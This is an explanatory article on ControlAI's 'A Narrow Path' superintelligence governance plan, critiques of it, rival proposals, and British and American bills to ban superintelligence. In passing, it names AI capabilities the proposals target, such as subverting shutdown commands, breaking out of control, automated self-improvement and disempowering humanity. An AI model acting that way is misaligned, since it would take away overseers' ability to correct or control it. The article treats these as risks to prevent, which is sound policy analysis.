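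Docker doubted that theory usually comes first, since engineers developed the steam engine by tinkering and the theory came later. Miotti agreed that companies can build AI this way and already do, but said they have no way to make it safe. When a factory explodes or a plane crashes, other people learn from the accident, but after an accident with superintelligence there may be nobody left to learn. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb could at least calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere. He also mentioned bombs that proved far more powerful than their makers had expected. In the best-known case, the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, the explosion was about two and a half times as strong as predicted and spread fallout over inhabited islands. The designers had a mature theory and still badly underestimated the yield, so a science of intelligence would probably need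 a generous safety margin too.

Phase 2 would also make AI safe by design. Developers would specify exactly what a system may and may not do, then prove mathematically that it complies. Engineers already use this method, called formal verification, for some of the software in military helicopters and nuclear plants. Proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Miotti said AI was already speeding up this kind of work, and pointed to AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind. But seL4 is an ordinary program, and a requirement such as "never crashes with a memory error" is fairly easy to state precisely. Nobody knows how to specify "does not harm people" with the same precision, or how to prove much about how a model made of billions of trained numbers will behave.

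Miotti answered that developers do not have to prove everything at once. They could start with a system's core components, or prove that it is safe if it has only a certain amount of compute and no internet access. Such a proof holds only if its assumptions are true, including that the model stays offline.

More capable systems would become acceptable once developers could predict what a system will be able to do, guarantee what it will not do, and make sure that its failures are mild. Miotti did not say who would decide whether these conditions had been met. The Executive Board is a natural candidate, but some of its permanent members would have a lot to gain from early approval. Even if the conditions were met, whoever controls transformative AI could have enormous economic and military power, which is why Miotti wants GUARD to commit in advance to sharing the benefits. He thinks people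 should decide democratically which kinds of work to keep for themselves, and he would like political leaders to remain human.

### The red-teaming sprint

In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, which organises hackathons on AI safety, invited people to red-team the plan by looking for ways it could fail. In an entry preserved in Longterm Wiki, Giftson reviewed all six Phase 0 policies and criticised vague definitions, a licensing system that treats countries or companies unequally, and a lack of planning for rare, extreme events. Giftson proposed oversight starting at chip manufacturing, and a moratorium on all general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up. The moratorium would go well beyond what ControlAI says it wants. Giftson also found that states need more incentives to sign, which the reviewer picked out as one of the useful points. Docker had found the same gap with Nigeria.

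Another entrant asked how Phase 0 would work in China and found that it depended on four doubtful assumptions. Bilge and Kasten, who co-wrote the plan, gave feedback on the entrant's draft.

The plan assumes that regulators can be independent of politics. The entrant argued that in China the central government, local governments and industry all put pressure on them. One example is Ant Group, a payments company whose share sale the authorities halted in 2020, two days before trading was due to start. In that case political pressure seems to have made the regulators stricter, so a Chinese leadership that wanted the treaty might enforce it more strictly than an independent agency elsewhere would.

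The entrant suggested copying China's civil nuclear sector, where regulators sit inside Party-led ministries but work alongside IAEA inspectors. Technical competence and outside checks partly make up for the regulators' lack of independence. This is a sensible approach for declared data centres, but it would do less about a secret training run, because China decides which civilian nuclear sites to open to inspectors and would presumably want the same right for AI.

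Beijing might also be sincere and still fail to control the provinces. During a national campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Local officials could shield an AI company in the same way if it brought them growth and prestige. It would be hard to write distrust of these officials into a treaty, so the entrant proposed that the international body offer them training and equipment, which would also let it monitor them. Tighter central control might also help, but the entrant was unsure because it conflicts with the independence that the plan asks for.

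Even if both levels of government enforce the rules, companies may evade them. Pinduoduo, a Chinese retail company, made apps that exploited flaws in Android to collect excessive data and interfere with rival apps, and its internal oversight was too weak to stop this. The entrant proposed record-keeping built into the chips and supervision by the existing Party committees inside technology companies. The entrant acknowledged that evasion is a risk in any country, but expected more of it where competition is fierce and companies have less to fear from the courts.

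Finally, the plan needs governments to keep wanting the treaty. In 2025 China still struggled to produce the most advanced chips at scale, so it had reason to comply to keep its access to foreign markets. That reason will weaken as its chip industry improves. A state does better by defecting once the expected gain from racing ahead exceeds the benefits it would lose plus the likely penalty, and a state that makes its own chips has less to fear from a penalty. The entrant thought the United States was already in this position.

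"A Narrow Path" deals with defection in Phase 1. The entrant considered this too late, since governments will weigh whether to defect before they sign anything. The entrant would threaten trade restrictions and offer rewards from the start. The rewards could include access to markets and to chips with built-in monitoring, prestigious roles at GUARD, exclusive use of the best safety-tested models, and an early promise to share the profits of transformative AI.

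All of this is argument from analogy, and no one has tested an AI treaty on a Chinese regulator or company. Officials in Hebei who switched off a pollution monitor knew the smog would not kill everyone. If China's leaders came to believe that superintelligence might kill everyone, they would have a much stronger reason to make the provinces obey.

The entrant said the worst lesson anyone could draw is that an agreement with China is impossible. That claim is probably wrong, and making it could signal bad faith before talks begin. The United States and its leading laboratories may be the bigger obstacle. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, also sees little reason for Washington to cooperate, because many of the largest AI companies are American. It thinks a durable system may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating. This is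 a problem for "A Narrow Path", because ControlAI expects the crisis it fears most to leave no survivors. A smaller disaster would have to frighten governments while leaving them in charge, or ControlAI would have to persuade them without one.

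## Rival plans and the campaign that followed

Mowshowitz thought more highly of "A Narrow Path" as a whole than of its individual clauses. In October 2024 he called it very far from a model bill and said everyone involved understood that writing it into law immediately would be premature. But he admired that it started from where humanity needs to go and worked back to what would get it there, rather than from what seemed achievable at the time.

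He therefore read the plan as a claim that these measures would plausibly be enough, and that nobody has a less onerous plan that would also be enough. A critic can answer that the measures would fail, that milder ones would be enough, or that there is no problem to solve. Mowshowitz wanted critics to commit to one of three positions: building superintelligence under current conditions will turn out fine, nobody will build it under anything like current conditions, or people must prevent anyone from building it soon "at almost all costs". Anyone who thinks it is too early to say should want governments to gather information and avoid steps that would make the plan impossible to carry out later.

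A commenter on LessWrong objected that there is a large gap between "fine" and worth preventing at almost all costs, and guessed that by "fine" Mowshowitz meant something like "we don't all die". The objection seems right. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% doesn't think things will turn out fine, and might support inspections and compulsory testing but oppose dissolving companies. Mowshowitz could reply that even a 1% chance of everyone dying justifies very large sacrifices. Perhaps it does, but the argument is then about how large they should be, which the three positions don't address.

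### A stricter plan and a looser one

In 2024 there were few plans to compare "A Narrow Path" with. Two groups have since published detailed alternatives, one harsher and one milder.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft international agreement in November 2025. States would monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24, a tenth of ControlAI's licensing threshold and about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. A data centre at ControlAI's licensing limit could do 10^24 operations in under four months, and 10^22 in 28 hours. States would also track AI chips, verify how their owners use them, and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. "A Narrow Path" restricts such research only when AIs do it. MIRI's researchers think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted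 it today, though advances in AI could weaken it, and they concede that the political will does not exist yet.

The milder alternative came out in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, companies would have built it a year later. *AI 2040* calls this policy Plan A. AI keeps advancing in the meantime, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. All AI research becomes public. As *Total research transparency would be nice* explains, governments look at one another's research, discuss anything they dislike and perhaps agree to ban it. "Mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which states stand to lose their computing hardware, backs the arrangement.

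| | A Narrow Path | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Licence above 10^25 FLOP, plus four safety conditions | Monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24, ban on dangerous research | Whatever research the parties agree to ban |
| Duration | At least 20 years | Until humanity is ready | Until 2040 |
| Enforcement | National regulators, an international commission, sanctions | Chip tracking, checks on chip use, inspections | Open research, verification, threat to compute |
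| Exit | A science of intelligence and proofs of safety | Left open | Gradual, supervised progress to superintelligence |

According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection to Plan A was that superintelligence is not coming any time soon, so nobody should make large sacrifices to slow it down. People who believe this have little reason to oppose a law that bans only superintelligence, since it would forbid something nobody can make. They object mainly to controls on the AI that comes before superintelligence, which make up most of all three plans.

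A LessWrong reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* had the opposite worry. Under Plan A, reasoning models reach the level of top human experts, and millions of them are at work. The reader did not believe this could continue for 14 years without producing superintelligence, and expected it within a few years. MIRI has long made a related complaint. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk that predates Plan A, a MIRI researcher said that some plans leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. However, the researcher's example was a plan for American companies to race ahead of China, which is far faster than Plan A.

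Plan A's safeguard is that the whole process stays reversible, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan. This may be optimistic. A summary of the interview mentions that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Switching off the AIs would by then stop most of the economy, so a government would need very good evidence of danger to do that.

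The AI Futures Project does not think a ban can last. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it believes people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Supporters of Plan A add that it would be a mistake to stop for 30 years and then advance very quickly, and that MIRI's agreement has no exit plan. A defender of the agreement replied that a government able to choose its pace today could also choose a slow one after the halt, unless the situation had changed too much by then. The defender also said that MIRI intends people to build superintelligence eventually. Another critic suggested keeping most of Plan A but building far fewer data centres. Algorithms would still improve, but much more slowly, and the critic guessed that in many cases this alone would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

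Both alternatives cast doubt on the claim Mowshowitz found in "A Narrow Path". If MIRI is right that a halt has to cover human research as well, ControlAI's measures are not enough. Plan A could be the less onerous plan that nobody had in 2024, although AI companies would have to give up their research secrets and might find that onerous too. The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, calls it only "the least bad plan we currently know of".

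### One lawmaker at a time

ControlAI turned its plan into a campaign. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan*, from 2025, calls for designing policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then informing everyone with a part in the democratic process and persuading them to take a position. ControlAI took the policies from "A Narrow Path" and condensed them into briefs for individual countries. In the briefs, it asks for most of Phase 0: bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, along with the licences and safety justifications. It still aims for an international treaty eventually, but does not request GUARD.

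ControlAI meets lawmakers, tells them plainly about the risk of extinction and asks for their public support. It invites others to do the same without joining the group. In a British pilot of less than three months, more than 20 parliamentarians from several parties gave their support, over a third of those briefed. The total, which includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, passed 100 in December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* now puts the total at more than 125 and reports that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany since November 2024.

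These supporters did not all endorse "A Narrow Path", or even a ban. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and one of the supporters, says they regard superintelligence as a danger to national and global security and back ControlAI's demand for binding rules on the most powerful systems. A politician could agree with that and still want nothing stronger than compulsory safety tests.

Besides gathering signatures, the campaign sparked two debates in the House of Lords and led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, according to ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). At a Canadian hearing, Leahy asked for much the same from Canada, along with limits on precursors such as AI that improves itself (openparliament.ca).

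Canadian politicians then signed a firmer statement than the British had. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, launched in June 2026, calls on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. It does not call for a domestic ban. More than 30 MPs and senators backed it, days before the government released its national AI strategy, as AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* notes. But the published list has only 13 names. One of them, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois MPs, who must make up more than half of the total. The other names include Liberals and Conservatives, so support crosses party lines, but a party's collective decision is weaker evidence than individual signatures that persuading lawmakers one by one works.

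### The British bill

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise, circumvent or displace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition avoids having to measure general intelligence, but a court would still have to decide what a system could do to the army without a real-world test.

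Automated AI research would be a crime in itself. The Home Secretary would monitor compute and write rules to stop developers from materially improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop weapons on its own. For example, developers would have to avoid rewarding these abilities and filter related material out of their training data. Individuals who broke the main ban could go to prison for life. Companies could pay up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would order the model destroyed. Inspectors could test a model without letting its developer watch.

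The offence is broader than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Work designed to improve one of the listed skills counts as facilitating superintelligence, so a company that deliberately trained a model to break into computers by itself would risk the heaviest penalties. This would apply even if the model was meant for testing customers' security, because the bill expressly rules out good intentions as a defence.

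Much of this comes straight from Phase 0, including the ban on AIs improving AIs and the list of forbidden capabilities. The bill defines an "AI system" as one whose behaviour its developers have not fully specified in advance, which is close to the plan's idea of a found system. It would also oblige ministers to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold an international meeting every six months. But it has no FLOP figure, no licences and no end date. Leaving thresholds to regulations makes it easier to lower them as algorithms improve, but it also gives the Home Secretary a lot of power, whereas "A Narrow Path" wanted a regulator protected from politicians. The bill also contains a drafting error, as the penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection.

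More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and ask him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue a treaty. This is a much clearer commitment than the coalition's statement, though fewer people have made it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the government did not consider the bill the right approach and that its second reading was due on 13 November. Bills of this kind very rarely become law without government support, and this one has not become law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers are exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

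The government explained its thinking more fully when it rejected a separate proposal for an emergency AI "kill switch". It argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if the same systems remained available or were developed elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The argument also applies to Sobel's bill, which would not punish work done wholly abroad. It is less convincing because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, and the bill would cover any project with a substantial part of its technical work done there.

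### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Their outline of the bill does not mention ControlAI, which says it has written its own draft bill for the United States and has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff there.

The bill would ban any AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also ban any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a much lower threshold than substantially surpassing it, which puts the bill closer to Miotti's 2023 draft treaty than to "A Narrow Path". A strict regulator might decide that the bill covers some models already on sale.

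The ban would be permanent. Development of the most advanced systems below that level would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules, and companies would then need federal approval to deploy them. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. The plan would similarly make companies remove a model's ability to break out. Like the plan, the bill would allow the government to dissolve offending companies. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also want the United States to try to prevent superintelligence everywhere through international agreements and export controls.

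Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass because Republicans control Congress and lawmakers have struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump has also resisted calls for more oversight, which puts him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.
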